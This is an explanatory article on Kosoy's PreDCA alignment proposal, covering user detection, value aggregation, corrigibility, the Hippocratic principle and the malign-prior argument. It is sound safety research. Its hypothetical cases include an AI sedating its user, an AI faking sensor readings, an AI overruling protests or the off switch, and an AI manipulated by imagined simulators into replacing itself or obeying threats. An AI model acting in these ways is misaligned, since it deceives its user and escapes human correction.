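| Carla | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Carla reads every symbol, but the camera can't see her, so she has no loop with the AI. With a threshold of 1.5 bits, Ana is the only user. The AI discards the hypothesis at 0.8 bits, because Ben also qualifies, and at 2.5 bits, because nobody does.

The length of the early period matters in the same way. If it lasts a week, Carla can ring Ana with suggestions and influence the AI through what Ana types. If it lasts a tenth of a second, even Ana has no time to react.

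### When someone else is in the room

Suppose Ben walks over and stands next to Ana while the AI starts up. Both now score 2 bits, so with a threshold of 1.5 both count as users. The AI discards every accurate hypothesis, because each contains two users. This leaves only inaccurate ones, such as one in which Ben is a lifelike dummy. Under the older rule of choosing the closest agent, the AI would keep the accurate hypotheses, but whether it chose Ana's values or Ben's could depend on who had the better view of the screen.

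*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups "as an exercise to the reader". It also speculates that groups may need no special treatment, because the AI itself could arrange superrational cooperation among everyone who could have affected the creation of this AI or one like it. Ben might then get some of the AI's help even if only Ana counted as the user. But the AI would still need to identify exactly one user first, so the suggestion wouldn't help while both of them were at the desk.

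A second AI could cause more trouble than Ben, for example a building-management system that reads the terminal and controls the office lights. It takes in all 3 bits of each symbol, and the camera picks up every change in the lighting, so it scores 3 bits to Ana's 2. If it counts as an agent, choosing the closest agent would select it instead of Ana, unless the classifier had already labelled it irrelevant. The fixed threshold would select two users, and the AI would discard the hypothesis.

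If Ana has gone to get coffee when the AI starts, the building system is the only user. The simple 2023 specification would not reject the hypothesis, because it has no separate step to check that the user is human. The AI would then infer the system's goal, such as keeping the electricity bill down, and pursue it.

Whether this can happen depends on a different threshold, the ADAM score above which a program counts as an agent. Setting it too low would make light controllers and thermostats candidates, while setting it too high might exclude Ana as well. Kosoy warns that engineers would have to choose this threshold carefully and make sure the room contains no other agents, or else risk the AI version of *The Fly*, in which a scientist's teleporter merges him with a fly that got into the machine.

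Even when Ana is alone in the room, some candidates overlap with her, such as the pair made up of Ana and her diary. Ana reads the same screen whether she is counted alone or as part of the pair, so causal closeness can't distinguish the two candidates. If the agent detector lists both, the AI finds two users and discards an accurate hypothesis about a room with one person in it. The detector would have to merge overlapping candidates or choose among them before the AI counts users, and Kosoy hasn't specified a rule for this.

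## Acting on the inferred values

After the AI discards every hypothesis with no user or several users, many remain, and each contains its own version of Ana with her own utility function. The AI can follow only one policy, so it has to combine them.

### One choice from many hypotheses

Suppose Ana is retiring and the AI has to find her a home. It has two hypotheses left, that she mainly wants quiet (weight 0.9) and that she mainly wants company (weight 0.1). The AI must sign a contract before it can find out which is right.

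| Home | Utility if she wants quiet (weight 0.9) | Utility if she wants company (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cottage by the sea | 1 | 0 |
| House at the edge of town | 0.8 | 12 |
| Flat in the centre | 0 | 20 |

If the AI multiplies each number by the weight of its hypothesis and adds up the results, the flat gets 2.0, the house 1.92 and the cottage 0.9. It takes the flat, although it is 90% sure that this is the home she would like least. This happens because of the scale of the last column, which is arbitrary. Multiplying a utility function by 20 changes neither the gambles Ana would accept nor her agency score, so her behaviour gives the AI no reason to use 20 instead of 1. If the AI rescales both columns to run from 0 to 1, the cottage gets 0.9, the house 0.78 and the flat 0.1, and it takes the cottage.

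Kosoy's 2022 outline calls for some normalization of this kind but doesn't specify which, and different methods give different answers. Suppose the Ana who wants quiet also dreads a house fire, which has a utility of −99 on her original scale. If her utilities are rescaled so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the cottage is now at 1 and the flat at 0.99. The flat then scores higher again, 0.991 to 0.9, even though no plan involves a fire. The utility functions in ADAM all lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't fix the scale either, because a function that ranges only from 0 to 0.05 also meets that condition.

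In 2022, Kosoy proposed a vote as an alternative. Each hypothesis ranks the policies and gets votes in proportion to its prior weight. The winner is a maximal lottery, which is a set of odds over the policies that no other set beats, on average, in a head-to-head vote. With only two hypotheses, the policy ranked first by the one with more weight always wins, so the AI takes the cottage.

Three hypotheses can produce a cycle. Give them weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and let them rank the homes as follows:

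- 0.40: cottage, house, flat
- 0.35: house, flat, cottage
- 0.25: flat, cottage, house

The cottage beats the house by 65 to 35, the house beats the flat by 75 to 25, and the flat beats the cottage by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery picks the cottage with probability 50%, the flat with 30% and the house with 20%. Voting makes the scale irrelevant, but it also ignores the size of the possible gains and losses. In the original example, the hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 would not affect the result even if, under that hypothesis, the cottage would make Ana suicidally lonely.

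The first version of PreDCA also had to combine values across people, because every human precursor counted. Within each hypothesis, it would have merged the values of Ana, Ben and their great-grandparents before merging across hypotheses, and the problem of scale arises at both steps. Singling out one user removes the need to merge across people.

### Bargaining between possible users

In its simplest form, the 2023 version has the AI maximize expected utility under its prior, using in each hypothesis the utility function of the user it finds there. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says this is probably not the best way to combine preferences, partly because it leaves no room for acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who can't affect each other but can work out what the other would agree to. It therefore suggests that the AI also infer each possible user's prior and then perform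 Nash bargaining among all the possible users, with the policy from the simplest version as the fallback if they fail to agree.

For two users, the Nash bargain is the policy that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their expected utilities under the bargain, and d₁ and d₂ are what the fallback gives them. Neither may end up below the fallback.

Suppose each version of Ana considers the two universes equally likely and cares about both. In the universe of the Ana who wants company, the AI could turn an old airfield into a nature reserve. She would lose 1 point, and the other Ana would gain 10. In the other universe, the AI could fund a street festival, and the Ana who wants company would gain 10 points while the other Ana would lose 1. The fallback policy includes neither project, because in each universe it considers only the values of the Ana who lives there. If the AI does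 both, each Ana's expected gain is half of 10 minus half of 1, or 4.5, and the product of their gains rises from 0 to 20.25.

The trade depends on each Ana giving some probability to the universe she doesn't live in. If both were certain of their own universe, bargaining would change nothing, because the fallback already maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, and any change that helped one without hurting the other would raise that sum.

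Bargaining doesn't solve the problem of scale. For a given fallback, the Nash product picks the same policy whatever units the users' utilities come in, but the fallback itself depends on those units. In the example of Ana's retirement, the fallback is the flat with the raw numbers and the cottage with the rescaled ones. Each is already the best option for one of the two Anas, so if both are certain of their own universe, they have nothing to bargain over in either case. Kosoy may yet replace this step. In a later comment on the overview, she called infra-Bayesian haggling, Hanna Gabor's approach to multi-agent systems, the most promising direction in that area.

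### Doing better than Ana

Kosoy wants the AI to be a superimitator, which pursues Ana's goals much more effectively than she does. An AI that simply copied Ana would be no help with anything she can't already manage. Kosoy contrasts superimitation with inverse reinforcement learning, which usually aims to match the expert, or to improve on the expert only by being less noisy.

Kosoy expects the AI to infer an agent's utility function almost perfectly only as the agent's score goes to infinity. But an agent with an infinite score already behaves optimally, so the AI has nothing to improve. If Ana's score is finite, the AI could pursue her goal more skilfully than she does, but it would have the goal slightly wrong, and that error could cancel out the gain.

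A rough bound shows how these compete. Let δ be the amount by which Ana falls short of the best policy, measured by her true utility function. Suppose the AI's inferred function is never wrong by more than ε about any policy. The policy that looks best to the AI can then fall short by as much as 2ε, since the AI may overrate its own choice by ε and underrate the best one by ε. So we can be sure that it does at least as well as Ana only if

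2ε ≤ δ.

If Ana falls short by 0.2, an error of 0.05 is harmless, but an error of 0.15 might not be. Both the shortfall and the error ε should shrink as we consider better agents, but no theorem guarantees that ε shrinks faster.

Kosoy answers that the AI must have some advantage over Ana. One possible advantage is a larger set of actions and observations. Each thing the AI can do or perceive corresponds to something Ana can do or perceive, and the AI scores its history by translating it into her terms and applying her utility function. But if Ana loves good soup, such an AI could score well by giving itself sensor readings that translate as "tasting good soup" while she goes hungry. Kosoy notes that an AI seeming to have a person's enjoyment is very different from the person having it.

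Alternatively, the AI could act alongside Ana, seeing everything she sees and does and maximizing her utility function. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot helps a person whose reward only the person knows, except that here the AI knows Ana's whole policy in advance. If her utility function depends only on her own actions and observations, the AI can satisfy it by giving her a convincing illusion. Kosoy calls this an experience machine, after Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a device that supplies any experience its user wants. Kosoy also doesn't know how to build an AI that observes a person completely.

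Goals about computations, such as the goal of a hot dinner on Ana's walking holiday, might solve the soup problem and the illusion problem. Kosoy would still find this kind of advantage disappointing, because the AI would be superhuman only in its senses and limbs and might lose to competitors that think better.

She prefers to give the AI more computing power, using her theory of agents that reason about their own computations. The AI could run the same computations as Ana but faster, or some that she can't run at all. Suppose they both think up random plans and keep the best one, and the plans' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n plans is then worth n/(n + 1) on average. If Ana considers 9 plans in an afternoon and the AI considers 999, their best plans are worth 0.9 and 0.999 on average. Both averages approach 1 with unlimited time, but the AI's is higher at any deadline.

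This suggests a way around the difficulty about perfect agents. Kosoy thinks researchers will probably have to study the limit in which Ana and the AI can both run every computation, but approach that limit at different speeds. Ana would then be close enough to ideal for the AI to read her goal, and the AI could still help her. So far, Kosoy has only a plan for such a theorem.

More evidence also helps, which explains why Kosoy can define alignment using the user's own beliefs, even though Ana might be expected to want an AI with better ones. By this definition, an AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility *according to the user's own beliefs*. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that the coast road is open and a 40% chance that only the hill road is. If she drives herself, she takes the coast road and gets through with probability 0.6. An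 AI that starts from the same beliefs and checks a traffic camera gets through every time, so according to her own beliefs, she should let it drive.

### Why only the past counts

If the AI served whatever Ana wanted at the moment, it would have a reason to change what she wants. Suppose the best outcome it can achieve scores 40 out of 100 by her present values, but a heavily sedated Ana would give 100 to lying on the sofa. An AI trying to satisfy whatever she wants at the time would sedate her.

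PSI avoids this by inferring Ana's values only from her program as it was before the AI began to influence her. Lying sedated on a sofa scores close to zero by those earlier values, and the AI gains nothing by coaxing the present Ana into praising it.

The rule removes the AI's motive to change its own target, but it doesn't forbid the AI from changing Ana. It may teach her the piano if she always wanted to learn. It may also have a reason to talk her out of opposing a plan that it believes serves her earlier values. Whether it does depends on how much the earlier Ana minded manipulation.

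The drawback is that a later change in the user's values doesn't count by itself. Suppose that five years later, Ana reads a book about farming and decides that it matters how animals live. The AI can take this new conviction into account if the earlier Ana wanted her future convictions to count, or if her earlier values already implied it without her noticing. Otherwise, the AI will keep acting on her earlier values.

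The AI also has to learn about a period it never saw. One commenter pointed out to Soto that the AI can know the past only through what remains of it, such as photographs or the furniture someone chose for their house. An attacker could destroy these traces or plant false ones.

Soto answered that the AI reconstructs the whole past as part of modelling the world and then looks at what the user did there, rather than just searching for traces of the user. Erasing or forging evidence leaves physical traces of its own, so a capable enough AI should notice. The commenter asked whether the traces would be enough, and whether anyone could put a bound on this, since blowing up a lot of things at once surely destroys more than the AI could recover from elsewhere. Another commenter thought that anyone with a large digital footprint would leave enough behind, because the AI needs the person's preferences,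 not a perfect replica of the person.

As a fallback, Soto argued that an AI that can't reconstruct the past is less capable, and so less dangerous. Its abilities would probably fail in many places at once, rather than in a way that changes its goal and leaves everything else working. Soto conceded that if efficient reconstruction of the past is physically impossible, PreDCA might be slightly more dangerous for extremely capable systems.

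This reasoning works better for accidents than for forgeries. If Ana's brother rewrites ten years of her letters so that she seems to despise her children, the AI will still be excellent at chemistry and engineering, and only its picture of Ana will be wrong. An attacker would aim for that kind of failure. Protection against it depends on Soto's first answer, that the forgery leaves traces, and no one has worked out how many traces are enough.

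### Whether the AI would let itself be corrected

The AI has no reason to destroy evidence about Ana, because the evidence helps it choose. With the rescaled utilities, the cottage has an expected utility of 0.9. If the AI could find out which version of Ana is real before signing, it would get 1 in either case, so a truthful answer would raise expected utility by 0.1. If bothering her with the question lowers utility by only 0.02, the AI asks.

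But once the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the answer is worth only 0.01, so the AI stops asking. If Ana then says she hates the cottage or reaches for the off switch, the AI treats her protest only as evidence about the earlier Ana. Since it is already nearly certain about the earlier Ana, it may overrule the protest.

In 2022, Kosoy listed as one of PreDCA's weaknesses that once the AI is confident it has correctly identified its user, it defers only as far as the inferred utility function requires. The missing property is usually called corrigibility, which means that an AI doesn't resist when its designers try to modify it. Designers want it as a safeguard in case they got the goal wrong.

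She is not sure the insurance makes sense as people usually describe it, because a design mistake bad enough to spoil the AI's goals might also spoil its corrigibility. To address this, one has to specify which parts of the design are reliable, and the meaning of corrigibility changes with that choice. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she calls it "a not especially natural concept" and says she is relatively pessimistic about approaches that rely on it. She has also suggested that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger, since people might then catch a mistaken picture of the user early.

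Some later work is more hopeful about corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats it as a concrete, testable design principle, and says the main remaining difficulty is the ordinary machine-learning problem of learning accurate stand-ins for the values involved. But it starts from a proposition that naive maximizers of expected reward can't be corrigible, which generalizes earlier results about agents that resist shutdown. The simplest version of PSI also maximizes expected utility, so the proposition gives Kosoy's critics some support, though the rest of the paper disputes her pessimism.

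There is also an indirect argument that an AI with a well-chosen objective would be corrigible without separate work to make it so. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning algorithms bear on AI safety, explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* that an AI would score badly on such an objective if it seized control of its own off switch, so a proof that it scores well is also a proof that it leaves the switch alone. Byrnes doubts this will work, because he expects powerful AIs to improve their models of the world by planning and experimenting with their own thoughts. He argues that one would have to rule out bad behaviour directly before one could prove that such an AI scores well.

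### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy does think that a weak form of corrigibility might be feasible, and she proposed combining it with PreDCA. Her Hippocratic principle says that an AI shouldn't make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs. In simplified notation, it requires

E_υ[ max(0, V_υ(user) − V_υ(AI)) ] ≤ ε

at every time at which we might choose to measure the outcome. The average runs over the universes υ that the AI considers possible, V_υ(user) is the value the user would expect to reach alone in that universe, V_υ(AI) is the value with the AI in charge, and ε is a small tolerance. Because of the maximum with 0, a large gain in one universe can't pay for a loss in another.

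Suppose Ana, looking for a home by herself, would find one worth 0.5 under either hypothesis. The cottage is worth 1 if she wants quiet and 0 if she wants company, so with the original weights its expected shortfall is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If ε is 0.01, the principle rules out the cottage. The house at the edge of town is worth 0.8 or 0.6, both better than 0.5, so the AI buys it.

The principle also discourages the AI from resisting changes to itself. To justify resisting, the AI would have to be highly confident that doing so does no harm, and thinking it harmless on average wouldn't be enough.

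To show that an AI could satisfy the principle and still be useful, Kosoy described one that shares a keyboard with its user. At each step the AI either acts or hands control to her, and she keeps reporting how likely she thinks she is to succeed or fail, and when. The AI might find a way to raise her reports without improving her prospects, for instance by getting her drunk. To limit this risk, it uses quantilization, which means it picks at random from the best-looking fraction φ of the things she might do herself instead of looking for the action that would please her most. If her own behaviour would corrupt her reports with probability c, the AI's behaviour does so with probability at most c/φ. For example, if c is 0.1% over the next hour and the AI picks from the best tenth of her options, the probability is at most 1%.

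The hour matters because someone attempting a very hard task may expect to fail in the end but rarely expects to fail in the next hour. The AI makes a short manoeuvre, waits for an honest report that things look better, and then makes another, gradually steering the user towards success. A commenter raised chess as a concern because a computer's best moves can look like blunders to people. Kosoy replied that the AI would play much better than its user but not as well as a program built only to win. She conceded that it might not be able to compete with an unaligned AI without this constraint.

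A common way to restrain an AI is to penalize it for straying from a trusted policy. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) shows that this becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the baseline is a Bayesian model that merely predicts the trusted policy, which is a reason for caution about learned baselines. Kosoy's keyboard example also uses a learned model of the user, though with a different constraint. The principle itself is less exposed to this problem, because it compares the AI with the user's actual policy in each possible universe without blending those policies into one prediction.

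The principle does not stop an AI that is confident but mistaken. When the weights reach 0.99 and 0.01, the expected shortfall of the cottage drops to 0.005, which is within the tolerance, so the AI may sign for it even if it is wrong about Ana. The principle protects against harm from ignorance, as Kosoy intended, but her critics also want protection against confident mistakes.

### One person's quirks

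A powerful AI would apply Ana's inferred values to far more than her retirement. Soto's *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* raises this concern but grants that its crudest form, that the AI would impose Ana's choices on future generations, is probably misplaced. If Ana wants future generations to decide things for themselves, her utility function includes that preference, and the AI will leave the decisions to them.

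Soto worried that PreDCA might pick up local peculiarities along with the values nearly everyone would endorse. It starts from the messy behaviour of a particular person in a particular civilization, rather than from a small set of values that people understand and agree on. The biases are so many and so systematic that even a very good theory might fail to filter out these peculiarities, some of which could have awful consequences if an AI acted on them for centuries.

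Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, she cares about satisfying her current preferences, which may well include the long-term flourishing of humanity, and doesn't think humanity has any further "potential" that could matter independently of them. Soto thought most effective altruists would disagree, and Kosoy answered that most of them are confused about ethics.

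The reply assumes that the AI has inferred Ana's values correctly. If it has, and it pursues all of them, including her wish to let others choose and to go on learning, she can't consistently complain about the result. But Soto's point was that the AI might mistake a quirk for a value, and ADAM can't reliably tell the two apart. For example, it might treat Ana's habit of paying more for wine after seeing a large number as something she values. Such a mistake matters more under a rule that counts only the user's past, because she can't correct it by changing her mind.

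The reply also applies only to the user, since Ben has no reason to be content with a future that suits Ana's preferences. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* sketches what a group that built an aligned superintelligence by itself could promise everyone else. Kosoy is most confident about the first promise, that nobody should predictably regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. She adds that the AI should follow international law except to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war or to offer certain prisoners a way out. It should also use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions. When a commenter objected that the first promise would still allow the project to punish people who hadn't helped, Kosoy agreed that the promise should also rule out threats.

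These promises bind the builders, and PSI has no separate place to specify them. They would affect the AI only through the user's values, so Ben would have to trust that Ana meant them before the AI was switched on. He would be relying on her heavily, because Kosoy expects a full "sovereign" superintelligence to be easier to align, through PSI or something like it, than one whose makers confine it to a narrow task.

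## False hypotheses that put someone else in the user's place

Much of PreDCA's design guards against the AI deciding that its world is a computer simulation and mistaking the people running the simulation for its user. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that an AI with a simplicity prior could easily come to believe something like this.

### How a simplicity prior can favour a simulation

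Christiano's argument is about the Solomonoff prior, which gives weight to every program that could produce the data, and more weight to shorter programs. The best-known account of the argument is Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Suppose a Cartesian AI with this prior is trying to predict what its camera will show. Say the true hypothesis needs 500 bits for the laws of physics and 300 for the bridge rules that locate the camera.

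In another universe with simple laws of its own, intelligent life might evolve and want to influence what happens elsewhere. Its inhabitants could work out that an AI like this one will make important decisions. They could then compute what its camera would show and record the result somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. This hypothesis might need 550 bits for the laws but only 150 for the rules that find the recording. The inhabitants need no separate description because they follow from the laws.

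The totals are 700 bits and 800 bits, so the AI considers the simulation 2^100 (about 10^30) times more likely. The lengths here are invented, but the gap was also 100 bits when Kosoy explained the argument to Filan.

Both hypotheses predict the same pictures until the simulators intervene, so no evidence before then can distinguish them. But under the simulation hypothesis, the simulators decide what the AI will see next. The AI might predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a program they have chosen, and something horrible if it doesn't, so it replaces itself. When nothing wonderful happens, the hypothesis is refuted, but the new program is already in control. Filan added that the simulators could demand an exact course of action and threaten disaster for any departure from it. If the AI always obeys, it will never find out that the threat was empty.

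This can happen even if nobody is living in a simulation. The AI on Ana's desk is real and does real damage when it acts on a false belief. It only has to reason in general terms about which simple universes produce civilizations and what those civilizations tend to want, which it can do without running the other universe. Kosoy calls the study of these questions metacosmology.

Kosoy thinks the danger extends well beyond the Solomonoff prior. In a review in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she describes a being that wakes up in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. It soon understands their physics better than they do, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not, say, a village milkmaid. The theory that someone is simulating the world from its point of view explains this, so it tries to please the simulators instead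 of the wizards.

The being gets into trouble because it prefers simple explanations, takes a Cartesian point of view (it states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations), and is clever enough for metacosmology. Any powerful AI needs the preference for simplicity, and Kosoy considers it very dangerous to rely on an AI not being clever enough, which leaves the Cartesian point of view to remove.

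### Doubts about the argument

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the same comments that in any computable world, the Solomonoff prior is guaranteed to predict as well as the best program does, given enough data. Simulators who keep making false predictions therefore lose all their influence. Christiano replied that the simulators could save their false predictions for important decisions on which the AI gets no feedback. Wentworth also noted that the guarantee fails when the world reacts to the predictor's output, as it does to any AI that acts.

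Michael Cohen objected that the simulators can't know which feature of their universe the hypothesis reads as its output. If they have no information about this, intelligence won't help them guess better than chance. In the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano answered that they can try many features at once and ignore the ones nobody could control. The simulators only have to be easier to find than a camera on Earth that nobody designed to be easy to find.

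Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect a simplicity prior to make hidden agendas less likely. Ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and the instructions would probably also make its predictions worse. This argument works well against an agenda added to an otherwise accurate theory. It doesn't apply to Christiano's simulators, because the laws of their universe produce them without extra instructions and they make the hypothesis shorter.

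People who have thought about the argument for years still disagree about it. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) that it had never made sense to them. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that it depends little on the Solomonoff prior and can be replaced by a more general argument. Both posts are in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list that goes back to 2018.

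The third, Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), is by a former sceptic whom Kosoy and others partly persuaded. Wyeth had assumed that if good reasoning led to a belief in simulators, people should share that belief rather than call it an attack. This assumption fails because the Solomonoff prior assigns little probability to running on a computer. Under that prior, the data could have come from the inside of a star, so data from a robot is improbable and calls for an explanation. Simulators provide one, because they would only bother with decision makers. Wyeth compares this inference to arguing "I think, therefore God exists."

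But to succeed, the simulators need a universe that is simple, produces intelligent life fairly early and provides enormous computing power, and they have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. Their hypothesis loses weight the longer nobody intervenes. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

That may well be right, but a guess isn't much use to Kosoy, who wants a design that comes with a proof.

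### What it would do to PreDCA

PreDCA looks especially vulnerable because the simulators fit its description of the user so well. Under the false hypothesis, they started the AI, which makes them precursors. They can read everything it outputs and control everything it sees. If they slow the simulation down, they can also respond faster than Ana can. The 2022 rule chooses the closest agent, so the AI could mistake the simulators for its user, infer their values and pursue those values in the real world.

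The simulators could also stay hidden and tamper with Ana, so that the figure at the keyboard looks and types like her but her program has the simulators' goals. The AI would then correctly identify Ana as the user but be wrong about her values.

However, PreDCA's AI doesn't use bridge rules, because it finds itself by looking for its own program. In the example, that leaves 500 bits for the true hypothesis and 550 for the simulation, so the true one is now 2^50 times more likely. Running many copies doesn't help the simulators either. Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai that a civilization might run a trillion simulations of the AI's world, each with about the same weight as the real one, but IBP counts a program the same whether it runs once or a trillion times.

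The simulators' hypothesis could still be more likely than the true one if their laws were simpler than ours. At 490 bits, it would be about a thousand times more likely. Kosoy accepts that IBP doesn't get rid of malign hypotheses, and claims only that it removes their astronomical advantage.

Christiano doubted that this was enough. One possible safeguard is to let the AI act only when its plausible hypotheses agree, but that fails if the malign ones hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the true hypothesis must come within about 30 bits of them. Christiano thought simulators would still benefit from concentrating on influential agents, even without bridge rules. Kosoy asked what the simulation hypotheses would then explain, since without bridge rules only the laws of physics are left, and a simulation accounts for those no better than the truth does.

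She allowed one exception. If metacosmology explained the exact value of some constant of nature as the value that simulators like to use, and nothing else explained it, the AI would have real evidence of a simulation and would be right to take it seriously. She and Christiano didn't settle whether removing bridge rules is enough, and by the end he wasn't sure he understood how an IBP agent differs from other agents that judge policies by their consequences.

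### Discarding hypotheses with the wrong creators

Kosoy's first defence was the classifier, which has the AI discard any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. The AI discards such hypotheses however likely they are, so in principle the defence works even against odds of 10^30.

In practice, whether the classifier is enough depends on how much of the malign simulation hypotheses' probability it misses. If they start out 10^30 times more likely than the truth, a classifier that misses one part in a trillion still leaves them 10^18 times more likely. But if removing bridge rules has already reduced their advantage to ten to one, a classifier that misses one part in a hundred leaves them ten times less likely than the truth.

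Soto objected that the simulators would adapt. A rough model of human thinking can't screen them out, because some of the vast number of possible simulators will resemble humans as closely as the AI's hypotheses allow. The model would have to be very precise, and it could test only how a candidate computes, not what it is physically made of.

Soto's main worry was more general. The AI has to search a huge space of hypotheses to find the truth, and its hypotheses determine its actions. Searching for dangerous hypotheses might therefore be as hard as searching all the programs the AI could have been, which is the problem alignment researchers started with. Many other proposals also rely on approximate ways of pruning such a search, and Soto saw no reason to expect PreDCA's pruning to work better.

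Kosoy answered that she no longer thought the model of human cognition or the pruning was necessary. When she first proposed user detection, she expected to also need the search for malign agents, because a sophisticated enough simulation hypothesis might make a malign agent the user. By the time of the exchange, the only filter she still wanted was the rule that discards hypotheses with several users or none, and she was relying on an unproved theorem for the rest.

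### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

This theorem is modeled on a result Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose Ana and Ben start with the same prior but see different weather forecasts, so she gives rain a 70% chance and he gives it 40%. When they compare numbers, each learns something about what the other has seen, and both revise. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004) explains that once both know the two numbers, know that they both know them, and so on, the numbers must be equal.

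Much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem is about its assumption that agents share a prior. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) extends the result to any physical theory that gives joint probabilities for measurement outcomes, including theories more exotic than quantum mechanics, but still requires a shared prior.

Cartesian agents can't meet that requirement. Alice and Bob might have identical code and identically written priors, but "my camera goes dark" refers to Alice's camera in her prior and Bob's in his. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to target her, so she will find the idea that she is in a simulation more plausible than he does. If Bob also comes to believe he is in a simulation, he will probably believe in different simulators, who are interested in him. Kosoy told Filan that she sees the malign prior as a failure of Aumann agreement,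 because the AI has much the same evidence as its user but reaches a conclusion that the user shouldn't.

A commenter asked why an AI would be fooled by the simulators' story if Kosoy herself, after thinking it over, would not. The same point applies here. The summoned being believes the story but the milkmaid doesn't, and an AI and its user may not be equally attractive targets either.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* informally states the conjecture that two IBP agents will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. IBP has no general rule for updating beliefs, so "reach similar beliefs" here means that the agents come to act as if they believed similar things.

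Kosoy argues for it as follows:

1. Suppose that in some possible universe, simulators have a reason to simulate Alice's point of view.
2. Alice observes Bob closely, so the simulators can't reproduce what she sees without also simulating Bob.
3. Bob is an IBP agent, so he expects to find himself wherever a universe runs his program. That includes a simulation that someone made for Alice's sake.
4. This universe therefore accounts for Bob's observations as well as it accounts for Alice's. Since they started with similar priors over universes, they give it similar credence.

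With the AI in Alice's place and Ana in Bob's, the conjecture implies that every hypothesis the AI settles on contains Ana in a close causal loop with the AI. It also implies that Ana would accept each of these hypotheses if she could reason as well as the AI does.

The AI would still have to take a simulation hypothesis seriously if the simulators' universe had simple enough laws, and so would Ana. But she would remain the user under that hypothesis, and the AI would still be working for her. If she would give in to the simulators' threats after seeing the evidence, the AI might give in on her behalf. The conjecture protects her from an AI with stranger beliefs than her own, but not from beliefs that she ought to share.

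A Cartesian AI might also discover physicalism without anyone building it in. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy suggested that one of its hypotheses could be a physicalist agent whose goal is to predict the AI's observations well. This might help against simulators, but she worried that it would be "out of the frying pan and into the fire". The AI would then contain another agent with its own goals, and such agents in different Cartesian AIs would have no reason to agree with each other.

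### Soto's attempts to get a simulator past the user test

Soto tested the new defence by trying to design a simulator that could beat it. In the first attempt, the simulators slightly vary what the AI sees depending on what they are doing at each moment, and they read its outputs faster than the simulated Ana can. This makes their loop with the AI tighter than hers. Kosoy replied that under the fixed threshold, the AI would discard this hypothesis because it contains two users.

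Soto then asked whether the simulators could put themselves inside the threshold and push Ana out. Kosoy said they couldn't, because the simulation has to match what the AI observes or the evidence will refute it. The AI observes Ana responding to it as it responds to her, so the simulators have to reproduce that loop to fool the AI.

But the AI doesn't know every detail of its surroundings. Soto suggested that simulators could change details the AI is still uncertain about, such as parts of Ana's brain, so that information took longer to get through her. Kosoy answered that a small delay wouldn't matter. If the threshold is two seconds and Ana normally reacts in 0.6, an extra tenth of a second still leaves her well under it. To make her too slow, the simulators would have to add 1.4 seconds, and the AI would see that on camera. Soto accepted this.

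The reply depends on a comfortable margin and on the true hypothesis also passing the test. If Ben were at the desk, the true hypothesis would fail, and a simulation in which only one agent passed would have much less competition.

Kosoy herself raised the more worrying possibility that the simulation might contain such a rough version of Ana that the AI doesn't recognize her as an agent. The simulators would then be the only users, and the AI would keep the hypothesis and serve them. This possibility also breaks the third step of the argument about Alice and Bob. If the simulators run only a crude imitation of Bob, he has no reason to expect to find himself in the simulation, and he and Alice can disagree.

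Kosoy suggested two possible solutions. The agent detector could also accept rough simulations of people, or any simulation good enough to fool the AI might already be an agent with goals similar to Ana's. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that it is unclear whether a rough copy would be good enough, because the AI must be unable to tell it from the real person. But the AI sees only some of what Ana does, so a copy could type and frown as she does without knowing how she would behave in a flood, if the subject never came up. PreDCA infers her values from her whole policy, so if the detector accepted this copy, PreDCA might identify the right person and still get some of her values wrong. The second solution would require a proof that similar observed behaviour implies similar goals, which Kosoy left for later mathematical work.

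Soto's last objection was that no procedure could reliably keep simulators out, because there are too many possible attacks and too many hypotheses to check. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where protocols can be secure against every attack their model covers. The proofs typically show that anyone who broke the protocol could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be intractable, so they don't need to check each attack separately. Soto conceded that a large variety of attacks doesn't make a defence impossible.

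Cryptographers can say exactly what an attacker is and what counts as a break, but Kosoy has yet to do this for simulators. In the comments on Xu's post, she said she had neither a proof nor a formal statement of the agreement theorem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also points out that a provably secure protocol can't help someone who uses their birthday as a password. The equivalent mistake in PreDCA might be setting a threshold slightly too low or having a second person in the room.

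### Whether agreement requires shared goals

When Kosoy first sketched the conjecture in 2022, she wrote that it might also require the two agents to have similar utility functions.

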